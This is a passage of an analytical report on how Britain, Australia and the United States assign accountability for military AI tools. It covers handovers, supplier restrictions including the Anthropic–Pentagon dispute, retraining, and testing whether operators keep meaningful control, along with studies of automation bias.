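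Each organisation's executive board must give the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance backed by auditable evidence. The statement covers the whole organisation, while individual projects go through a separate approval process that can send the riskiest to ministers.

Paragraph 102 covers handovers, for example from a development organisation to an operational one. The senior officer in the organisation handing over the product must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper accountability mechanisms. The new senior officer "must understand and accept the risk of using the product". The word "understand" is important because an officer who has never heard about the summer pictures would be accepting the tool without understanding its risk. The paragraph does not specify what the officer must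 read first or require written acceptance.

The UK Ministry of Defence described its directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", and it asks only that older systems comply as far as possible. It also promised to review the directive at least every two years. Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be the latest public version, and a policy tracker still listed it in April 2026.

The ministry left the details of the senior officer's role to Part 2. In 2025, *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a discussion tool developed with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, described Part 2 as an existing toolkit for assessing ethical risk that was not publicly available. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, describes some of its contents. Project teams answer five opening questions, one of which covers how the system might fail, whom a failure would affect, how people might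 misuse the system and what might happen if they did not use it.

### What Britain has shown so far

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), defence organisations were then nominating an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer". By November, the senior officer's title no longer included the word "accountable".

The newer title fits the job better. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence's report on the senior officers' first year, says that they do not develop, test or certify AI systems, and are not responsible for technical delivery, system-level assurance or operational deployment. It calls the role "strategic and facilitative". Local managers deal with most risks and escalate the more serious ones. Seventeen organisations had nominated an officer, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the nuclear weapons company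 AWE.

This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 102. An officer who is not responsible for assuring individual systems must still understand and accept the risk of using a particular product. The officer will probably rely on a specialist or a local risk owner, whose judgement will matter more than the officer's acceptance. The senior officer's name on a handover form would therefore not be enough to show who is accountable for the vehicle tool.

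The ministry based its report on the organisations' first assurance statements. It concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity but implementation was still at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. The biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. The ministry also expected more transfers from research and acquisition teams to operational organisations, some of which were setting up groups to keep oversight continuous.

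The ministry did not publish the individual statements. Its report does not give the number of AI systems in use, describe a completed handover or disclose whether any senior officer has ever refused one. It ends with a promise to act on "recommendations" but does not list them. The organisations were assessing themselves, so their statements are better evidence that the posts exist than that the posts are effective.

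The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a meeting on 3 December at which officials discussed refreshing the AI policy and possibly making its governance clearer. The panel members, who are outside advisers, suggested case studies showing who makes decisions, beyond the senior officers. They also raised the problem of tracing how several AI systems had each informed small actions, and how people had checked them. The panel had not met since February, and members asked to meet more often.

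In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, a unit within the ministry, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook sets out who should produce evidence and who should escalate problems to whom. It also has templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and describes "system cards", which cover the wider system and its setting. But its material on law, ethics and governance, the subject area of paragraph 58, was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

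In a June 2026 review of JSP 936, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive. These include managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow treat the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities.

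### Australian and American sign-off

Australia makes one official accountable at a time. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, require an "Accountable Officer" for each AI capability "in its present state". This officer could be the capability's manager or sponsor, or the authority in charge of its design. The officer must document and accept the technology's risks, limits and controls, and communicate them before passing responsibility to the next officer. The department must also document the transfer.

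Officials remain accountable for what they contributed at earlier stages, and an officer who delegates a task is still accountable. This applies to the project owner in the lorry case, who may have moved to another post before the strike. The new Accountable Officer would answer for the tool as it stood on the day of the strike, and the former owner would answer for having accepted it without an error rate on its reports.

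The American senior review is much narrower. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, three top Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research under secretary. Certain supervised defences against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

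| Country | Who signs or accepts | What they sign or accept | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Executive board | A statement about AI across the organisation | Every year |
| Britain | Receiving Responsible AI Senior Officer | The risk of using a particular product | When it moves between organisations |
| Australia | Accountable Officer for the current stage | The technology's documented risks, limits and controls | Before transferring responsibility |
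| United States | Three senior Pentagon officials | Approval of an autonomous weapon | Before formal development and again before fielding |

The American officials are the most senior, and they decide on a specific weapon, but they would never see the vehicle tool because it only gives advice. The British and Australian rules both cover the tool, but the Australian rule makes it easier to find the person who is accountable for it on a given day. The British directive can make this just as easy if somebody writes the paragraph 58 statement and includes names.

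American buyers have weaker guidance for tools that fall outside the senior review. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the Pentagon's route for buying software on scenarios that included AI for targeting. It found that AI controls often exist in principle but do not consistently appear in the guidance that programmes follow. Officials then have to know what to ask for. If they do not, the programme is likely to depend on local expertise or the contractor's preferred approach.

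### What the supplier knows

The developer of the vehicle tool knows which pictures it was trained on, which ones it got wrong and whose software it contains. Users cannot discover most of this from the screen, but they know how long the analysts' shifts are and how the enemy has altered its lorries. Whoever signs for the tool needs both kinds of knowledge, and the contract largely determines how much of the developer's knowledge that person can get.

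Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. Its teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence and explain why any third-party software does not undermine confidence in the product. Someone must also document where all the training and test data came from. JSP 936 uses weaker wording for contracts, which "should consider" access to the data, algorithms and models throughout the system's life, and "should" settle who owns them.

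The ministry makes a similar distinction between AI it receives from allies and AI it shares with them. When British forces use foreign AI, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and somebody must supply a statement of assurance. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner's use would fit the policy.

Standard British contracts do not yet secure the access that the directive recommends, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), Di Cooke's brief for the Washington think tank CSIS. The ministry wrote its standard terms with patents, designs and technical documents in mind, and they do not properly cover training data, test data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Cooke proposes clauses on each of these. Suppliers would also have to disclose which other companies'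 models they use and where the system runs, and leave a copy of the model and its data with a neutral third party in case they fail or refuse to cooperate.

Faster procurement makes these clauses more urgent, because buyers have less time to find out what a supplier has not disclosed. In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken 6.5 years on average.

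Suppliers have begun to write their own assurance statements. Kennedy-Long (2026) signed *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* as the developer of NOVA, a training platform aimed at British defence organisations. The statement rates NOVA's residual risk, the risk that remains if all planned safeguards work as intended, as "moderate", which would keep approval within the buying organisation. Such a statement can be useful evidence because the supplier knows the product best. But the supplier benefits from a lower risk rating, so the ministry's own risk owner has to judge the evidence before relying on it.

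### When a supplier limits the use

A contract can also restrict the customer. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, uses a fictional British case to show how a supplier's limits might clash with fast procurement and operational need. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, have had a real dispute of this kind.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to the court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly in February 2026 that current models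 were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the company refused defence secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to remove the limits that month.

On 4 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November television interview in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The restrictions he described are broader than the two that Anthropic says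 it kept. As under secretary, Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

The courts reached different results because the two laws define the risk differently. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down and permanently blocked the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

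On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The judges accepted that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory procedures but called this harmless. They found that the Pentagon made the designation because of a refused contract term, not because of Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety.

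The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its contracts. Its contractors don't have to remove the model unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and had overlooked evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, maintaining that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. The full court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

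A usage limit controls in advance how a model can be used, but the company that sets it does not answer for the operation. A commander who must answer for it can reasonably object to a tool that might stop halfway through. But a limit that everyone knows about before acceptance is much like any other operating condition. If a contract rules out autonomous weapons, the officer who signs for the model knows not to build one around it.

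Limits that come from training are harder to handle because nobody can list every request a model will refuse. This is the strongest part of the majority's reasoning. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so Anthropic's worry about how far the ruling reaches has some weight.

A buyer can reduce the problem without settling who should set the limits. The handover papers can list the supplier's restrictions, the refusals testers found and what the unit will do if the tool refuses during an operation. CSIS also recommends a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws or materially changes a service. These measures do not change accountability for an attack, which stays with the commander whether the supplier has permitted every lawful use or only some.

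### A model retrained after acceptance

Suppose the Army accepts the vehicle tool in June for summer use, and its senior officer accepts the risk. In November the developer retrains the model on winter pictures and sends the unit an update that keeps the tool's name and screen. Does the June acceptance still cover the updated tool?

Under JSP 936, when the context of use changes, such as to winter conditions, the UK Ministry of Defence must re-examine how people exercise control and who is accountable. Before anyone reuses a retrained model, the risk owner must also be satisfied that they have the information to understand its risks, including known errors. Testers have to check old behaviour as well as new, because a model can lose abilities when it is trained on new data.

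None of these rules clearly requires a new acceptance by the senior officer. Paragraph 102 applies when AI is transferred, but the tool has stayed in the same unit. The duty therefore falls on the risk owner. If nobody has named the risk owner since June, the Army's valid handover form may cover a model it no longer uses.

The Australian rule avoids this gap because the Accountable Officer is accountable for the capability in its current state, including the winter model. But unless the supplier has to announce updates, an officer could become accountable for one without knowing about it. In the United States, the tool would not need a senior review before or after retraining. An autonomous weapon that has passed the review, however, would need another if its algorithms or the environment it is intended for changed substantially.

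Cooke's proposal for CSIS would separate routine updates from material changes. Retraining on fresh data for the same conditions would be routine and go through a faster check. A change in operating conditions would be material, so the winter model would need fuller approval. Contracts would set out in advance what triggers a decision to retrain, such as falling performance or incident reports, and name the person who makes it. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test after every small update. However, Cooke would give the routine decisions to the Responsible AI Senior Officer. The tool's own risk owner is better placed to make them, because the ministry describes the Senior Officer's post as neither operational nor technical.

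Even a routine update can invalidate the officer's acceptance of the tool. Suppose the developer retrains the tool on more summer pictures, and it now finds 97 of the 100 vehicle images instead of 95. It also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 9,900 images, up from 2 per cent. The analyst now receives 394 flagged images instead of 293. At two minutes each, they take more than 13 hours to check, compared with almost ten before. If the unit keeps the old two-hour shift, the time for each image falls from nearly 25 seconds to about 18. The human check is then weaker, even though the developer can truthfully report that the tool misses fewer vehicles.

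An acceptance should therefore apply to a particular version of the model, stated operating conditions and a stated number of people to check its output. If any of these changes, the risk owner should confirm or withdraw the acceptance. The confirmation could be quick for a small update, as long as it includes the new number of flags. The contract would also have to let the unit keep the old version running until the risk owner decides. Otherwise, refusing the update could mean losing the tool in the middle of an operation, and the risk owner would have little choice but to sign.

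## Testing whether a system leaves people enough control

A risk owner who has to confirm or withdraw an acceptance needs more evidence than a supplier's promise that a human stays in control. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that without proper assurance, a force may field a system before it is safe, or wait so long that it misses the benefits of a good one. Assurance of human control should include at least one test that the system could fail. Failure may mean doing without the system, because JSP 936 bars the ministry from adopting AI where the limits of assurance leave too much risk.

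### Listing the functions

A project has to establish what people are supposed to control before anyone can test whether they control it. The UK Ministry of Defence treats function allocation as critical to human-machine teams and requires projects to analyse it for every mode and level of autonomy. Paragraph 125 of its directive requires the analysis to ensure that "there is no accountability gap", meaning that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. The analysis must also explain how people keep the system safe and supply evidence for legal reviews and safety cases.

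For the vehicle-finding tool, an assessor could list the functions, write down who or what performs each one, and name the person accountable for the effect. Part of the list might look like this:

| Function | Done by | What could go wrong | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard images below the threshold | Software | Nobody sees a real military vehicle | Project owner, who accepted the threshold |
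| Check a flagged image | Analyst | A farm lorry goes into a report as a target | Analyst |
| Set the number of images per shift | Nobody in particular | Analysts rush their checks | Nobody |
| Notice that conditions have changed | Nobody in particular | The unit uses the tool in snow | Nobody |
| Approve a strike | Commander | Civilians die | Commander |

No one is accountable for the number of images or the change in conditions, although the software does not decide either one. An assessor could easily overlook the discarded images, because no person is involved in discarding them and nothing appears on a screen.

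The directive's reference to every mode also matters, because a project that analysed only the tool's normal setting would miss any changes to people's tasks in other settings. Suppose the tool has a setting for busy days that sends flags straight to the commander when the analyst falls behind. The commander then has to check images as well as approve strikes, probably without the analyst's training.

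The assessor has to check that each person named in the last column has the authority, information and time to affect the function beside their name, because names alone only show who would be blamed if something went wrong.

### Turning "sufficient" into a number

The NATO research group's sample requirements, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce, cover all six dimensions of control. They set out what a system "shall" do, with square brackets around the vague words that each project must replace. Each project also adds an acceptance test, usually with trained users in a live or simulated setting.

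The group's time requirement covers the time a trained person needs to understand the situation and the system, predict what the system will do, decide, and act. For the vehicle tool, a project might write, "The system shall send each analyst no more than 200 flagged images in an eight-hour shift." This allows two minutes for each image and 80 minutes for breaks. A tester can check this requirement by running a full day's images through the tool. On the day with 293 flags, the tool fails unless it can send the other 93 to a second analyst.

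Another requirement is that analysts understand the system. The project might write: "Shown 20 images, ten of them taken in snow or at dusk, conditions for which the tool is not approved, a trained analyst shall identify at least nine of those ten and wrongly reject no more than one of the others." If analysts fail, the tester has to find out why. The screen may not show the operating conditions, which is the developer's responsibility, or the training course may not have covered them.

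Someone has to justify these invented thresholds. The UK Ministry of Defence requires projects to demonstrate reliability with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Nine out of ten might be enough if the commander always has a second source, but too low if the analyst's report is the only evidence. The ministry also recommends that every requirement state how the project will show that it has been met. Deciding this early makes it harder for a team to pick an easy test after seeing the first results.

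Boardman and McNeish present requirements of this kind as a way to build technology that can support human control, but this does not guarantee that people will exercise it. An analyst who has two minutes for an image may spend ten seconds on it. Testers therefore also need to measure results, for example by planting mistaken flags and counting how many the analysts catch.

JSP 936 also allows projects to compare AI with whatever it replaces, under a principle called "globally at least equivalent". This comparison is useful for judging overall performance but a poor test of control. A new tool might lead to no more mistaken reports than the old method but leave analysts unable to catch the mistakes that remain.

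### A time budget

Suppose an armed drone finds a target, alerts its operator and fires 40 seconds later unless the operator stops it. The image of the target takes 4 seconds to reach the operator's station and 3 to appear on the screen. The operator then needs 15 seconds to understand it, 20 to consult the commander and 6 to send an order to stop. The whole process takes 48 seconds, so the order arrives 8 seconds after the drone has fired. Even a skilled and attentive operator would have only nominal control here.

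Leaving out the call to the commander would cut the total to 28 seconds, but it would also give the decision to someone else, and the force presumably had a reason for involving the commander. The project would have to redo its function allocation before claiming to have solved the problem.

An earlier warning would let the operator keep the decision. To give that warning 8 seconds sooner, the drone, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, would have to recognise the target from at least 220 metres further away. A more distant picture is harder to interpret. If the operator needs 25 seconds to understand it instead of 15, the earlier warning doesn't help, because it adds only 8 seconds.

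The commander could instead set tighter limits in advance, for example by allowing the drone to attack only radar vehicles in one empty valley and authorising the operator to stop it without asking. The operator then needs 28 seconds and has 12 to spare, but the arrangement works only while the valley stays empty.

If the default is to stop, the drone fires only if approval arrives within the 40 seconds, so a late answer means a missed target rather than a mistaken strike. This is the best remedy for the drone, preferably combined with limits on where it can fly, because the safety of people on the ground no longer depends on a fast reply. However, an enemy who knows that the drone stops without approval has a good reason to jam its link. The same default would be a bad choice for a ship's missile defences, where holding fire could let a missile sink the ship. The UK Ministry of Defence asks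 projects to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which roughly means stopping or carrying on.

The average response time can fit within the time available even when some responses come too late. Suppose the 20 seconds for consulting the commander is an average of four calls that take 10 seconds and one that takes 60 because the commander is busy. The whole process then takes 38 seconds in four cases out of five and 88 seconds in the fifth. Engineers then make the warning come 20 seconds earlier, which gives the operator 60 seconds instead of 40. The average of 48 seconds now fits, but the change has prevented no failures, because the operator could already stop the drone in the 38-second cases and is still too late in the 88-second ones.

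Slow cases are also likely to be the dangerous ones. A commander is hardest to reach when several things are going wrong, and jamming can delay images as well as blur them. Testers should therefore time the whole process under pressure instead of adding up the average times for each step in calm conditions. The requirement should specify the share of cases in which the operator must respond in time, such as 99 in 100, and what the system does in the rest.

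### What 60 successful trials prove

Suppose testers stage 60 situations in which the operator should stop the drone, and the operator succeeds every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 5 per cent, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent.

The testers find the limit at 95 per cent confidence by solving (1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate and the left side is the chance of 60 successes in 60 trials. This gives a *p* of about 4.9 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The test has therefore ruled out failure rates above about 5 per cent, but if the unit faces 400 such situations a year, it could still miss about 20 of them.

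Proving a lower rate needs many more trials. Testers must run 299 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 per cent, and almost 3,000 to reach 0.1 per cent. A single failure among the original 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If three operators do 20 trials each, the testers learn less than they would from 60 operators doing one each, because someone who misreads the display once may well misread it again. They also learn less if everyone sees the same stretch of road, because the trials then cover only one kind of difficulty.

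Only situations that call for an intervention count towards the 60. If a system makes mistakes in 2 per cent of cases, 60 ordinary cases would include only one or two mistakes to catch. Testers therefore have to plant errors among ordinary cases, and planting 60 at a realistic rate of 2 per cent would take 3,000 cases. A higher share of errors would save time but make operators more suspicious than they would be in service. The trial could then hide automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

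### Realistic users, workloads and enemies

JSP 936 requires projects to involve users in testing, including after they retrain a model. The people who built a tool are poor substitutes because they know its weaknesses and may compensate for them without noticing. A fair trial of the vehicle tool would use analysts from the unit, working a whole shift with the radio on and other reports to write. If the test setting differs from the real one, the directive requires the project to analyse and address the differences.

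The directive also calls for training that puts the team under stress and forces it to fall back on other ways of working. Such training is a useful test of control. For example, a tester could turn off the vehicle tool halfway through a shift to see whether the analysts can still search the pictures themselves. If they cannot, the commander has little practical freedom to stop using the tool.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires security analyses to cover enemies who feed AI misleading inputs, and projects must demonstrate that a system behaves safely outside its operating conditions. An enemy can also weaken the human check without touching the software, by giving the analyst more flags to review. Suppose it builds plywood lorries that appear in 200 extra images, and the tool flags 95 per cent of them. The analyst now has 483 flags instead of 293, so the time for each in an eight-hour shift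 falls from 98 seconds to about 60. A test of the model alone would not reveal this problem.

Testers need some independence from the developer. The ministry's directive provides for a separate team to verify a machine-learning model with data the developers have not used. Where possible, that team should collect its own data instead of taking a share of the original set. Pictures from one flight may show the same lorry in the same light, so a model can do well on pictures it has not seen because they closely resemble the ones it learned from.

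The directive requires projects to involve users in testing but does not specify who should run the trials. A supplier that runs its own trials can choose experienced operators and undemanding conditions. Someone whose budget and deadlines do not depend on the result should therefore choose the scenarios and set the pass mark, even if the supplier provides the equipment.

### What researchers have measured

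People's control is harder to measure than a machine's accuracy. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of research, divides the usual measures into those for humans, machines and the team as a whole. Machine measures are largely objective, while human ones, such as trust, rely heavily on subjective assessment. The survey favours combining all three. For the vehicle tool, this would mean asking analysts whether they felt in control and counting the planted errors they caught. If analysts felt fully in control but missed a third of the errors, that would be an important warning to the testers.

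*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a civilian study of partly automated driving, compared people's behaviour with their perceptions under different ways of sharing control with the car. It also sets out steps for designing similar experiments, including choosing objective measures that researchers expect to relate to people's sense of control. The method could help armed forces compare two versions of an operator's screen before buying either. The driving results may transfer less well, because a driver can see the road through the windscreen, while a commander may have only an old picture and a report.

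Military researchers still lack agreed measures of human control. NATO STO, the alliance's science and technology organisation, called for "robust evaluation metrics" for it after the symposium for which Boardman and McNeish wrote their paper. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on its senior officers describes some organisations adapting a central assurance framework to their own uses, and a minority that were not yet using AI. It contains no results from trials of whether people could intervene in time, so outsiders cannot tell how often a system has failed, although they can read what Britain requires its projects to test.

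### Retesting after a change

A test result, like an acceptance, holds only for the version, users and settings that the testers tried. A lower threshold or a new screen layout can make the result outdated even if the model stays the same. The UK Ministry of Defence requires projects to show that performance is still satisfactory after substantive changes to the computer system that runs the AI, such as a new processor.

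Some upgrades turn a system into a different kind of weapon. The European Defence Agency describes armed drones that have recently gained AI to track a target and adjust their final path towards it, so they can continue if they lose the operator's signal. The agency believes this turns a remote-controlled system into one with autonomy, possibly full autonomy. Trials in which operators always stopped the old drone do not show whether people can control the new one after a signal loss, because their orders can no longer reach it. Testers instead have to examine the limits set in advance on where the drone can go, what it can attack and when it must abort. Lawyers may also need to review the drone again.

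Repeating every test after every update would be wasteful, and the list of functions can help the project choose which ones to repeat. After retraining a model, testers should count the flags again and plant new errors. After redesigning a screen, they should repeat the test of whether analysts recognise unsuitable images. Moving to a new region could affect almost everything, including how long a picture takes to arrive.

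Boardman and McNeish expect that forces may sometimes have to redesign and test systems quickly in the field. Such tests can catch gross failures but show little about rare ones. If a system passes all 20 trials run in an afternoon, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. Until testers have run more trials, the unit could keep using the old version or put tighter limits on the new one.

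Between tests, JSP 936 requires people to monitor the system's performance and its surroundings. When AI supports risky decisions, a relevant expert should also check its output. Boardman and McNeish add that staff need a way to report a loss of control. If an operator only just stops a strike in time, a report is valuable because the operator's success would otherwise look like evidence that the arrangement works.

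### Systems approved one at a time

Linking systems can remove control that people had over each system when testers examined it alone. Suppose one operator supervises two of the armed drones under the tighter limits, which left 12 seconds to spare, and both drones send an alert at the same moment. Both pictures appear after 7 seconds, but the operator has to study them in turn and send separate orders, which takes 21 seconds for each drone. The second order therefore leaves 49 seconds after the alerts, 9 seconds too late, even though both drones passed their own tests and neither has malfunctioned.

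Linking systems can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the vehicle tool flags a lorry, and a second program using the same drone picture reports military activity at the same place. The commander may appear to have the two sources that the unit's rules require, but has only two interpretations of one source. JSP 936 recommends identifying alternative sources and their origins wherever AI advises an operator. The acceptance test for linked systems should include this step.

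The directive requires projects to consider failures that spread from one system to another, but gives them a good deal of freedom in how to test for these. Boardman and McNeish want assessors to formally examine human control in both the single system and the wider network, and to reassess it when systems are connected. Testers could plant a false flag in the vehicle tool and follow it through the network, recording who had a chance to stop it, how long that took, and whether the last person in the chain could find out where it came from.

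Someone also has to be responsible for that test. The vehicle tool's project owner has no authority over the second program, and the drone's owner may not know that either exists. A network such as Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web would create many such links. Each link needs a named person who can order a joint test and disconnect the systems if they fail it.

### Two ways to look for missing controls

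Testers can test only the controls that somebody has thought of. Two frameworks that Boardman and McNeish reproduce can help an assessor look for others. One is Britain's 2020 "sunrise" diagram of touchpoints along a weapon's life. The inner layer divides that life into six stages, the middle layer gives example activities for each, and the outer layer adds wider influences such as regulation and standards.

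The diagram is most useful for finding people who have been left out. An assessor can list who could affect the system at each stage and what they would need to know. For the vehicle tool, this should show that the tester knows all the pictures were taken in summer, but the officer who decides to use the tool in winter does not.

The other framework, by the researchers Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, is a grid with three layers of control: governance, the "socio-technical" layer of people working with technology, and engineering. Each layer has three boxes, for before, during and after deployment. Function allocation belongs in the socio-technical box before deployment, and incident analysis belongs in the socio-technical box afterwards. Limits for a particular mission belong in the engineering box during deployment. An assessor can use the grid for a system's whole life or for one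 operation.

A grid makes it easier to notice a missing kind of control. Boardman and McNeish's examples of governance during deployment are military doctrine, rules of engagement, command structures and legal advice. The state or its armed forces provide all of these, so that box of the grid contains no outside body that supervises how a force exercises control during operations.

Both frameworks can also make human control look stronger than it is if an assessor only counts the entries. Article 36's *Letter to the UK government*, a response to the British paper on the human role in autonomous warfare, raised the concern that Britain's approach could focus too much on early research and development. The group wanted more attention to control over specific decisions on the battlefield. This is a good reason to assess the boxes for deployment separately. The vehicle tool could enter service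 with careful requirements, independent testing and a complete legal review, and still leave its analyst too little time to look at the farmer's lorry.

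## How well people judge AI output

Even with two minutes for each flagged image, a second source to check and the authority to reject any flag, the analyst could still mistake the farmer's lorry for a military vehicle because the tool has already labelled it one. Psychologists have studied this effect since automated cockpits arrived, mostly with civilians. Several newer experiments with serving personnel or officer cadets found less blind trust in AI than many critics of military AI expected.

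### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting a machine's advice more often than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, such as a mistaken alert about a farm lorry (an error of commission), or to overlook something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement.

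In a typical experiment, people answer a question, see advice that the researchers have made right or wrong, and then answer again. People who switch to a wrong answer have relied on the advice too much, and people who keep a wrong answer after seeing right advice have relied on it too little. Researchers need to include both right and wrong advice, because someone who accepts all advice looks like an excellent judge as long as the AI is right. They also need to know how people do without advice, because people make many mistakes on their own.

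### Identifying aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so their results don't show who was misled.

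In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and this time separated good advice from bad. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for skill, knowledge of AI and other differences.

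Both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of all trials. That figure is probably too high, because Kahn and colleagues seem to have included cadets who gave the right answer before seeing any advice and kept it. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The analysis covered 516.

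The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are bad at a task have good reason to listen to an adviser, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of this difference in skill. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias could work. However, the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so the idea still needs a direct test.

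### Soldiers and targeting software

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), used a replica of a real targeting tool. It ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but more detailed information removed the difference.

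This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to computers, but officers can prefer human advisers and still trust both people and software too much. Suppose officers approved 70 per cent of the bad strikes that colleagues proposed and 60 per cent of those that software proposed. They would show algorithm aversion and still approve most of the bad strikes. So an explanation that makes officers trust software as much as they trust people is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify that trust.

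In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed short video clips to 81 trainee officers in Australia, who had to decide whether to fire a remotely controlled gun at someone carrying either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had labels imitating image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. In one set of clips, participants did much worse when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, so a correct label could have helped them if they had used it. The researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong, and they may have decided to trust only their own eyes. With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

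### Wrong advice in civilian experiments

Results from civilian experiments are less reassuring. For *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Lancaster University and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory asked 295 members of the public whether faces were real or computer-generated. Participants agreed with correct AI guidance on 30.5 of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40. People in an earlier study, who had no guidance, were right 67 per cent of the time, or about 13 mistakes in 40 faces. Compared with that rate, wrong guidance added about five mistakes and correct guidance prevented about four. Guidance attributed to a human had much the same effect.

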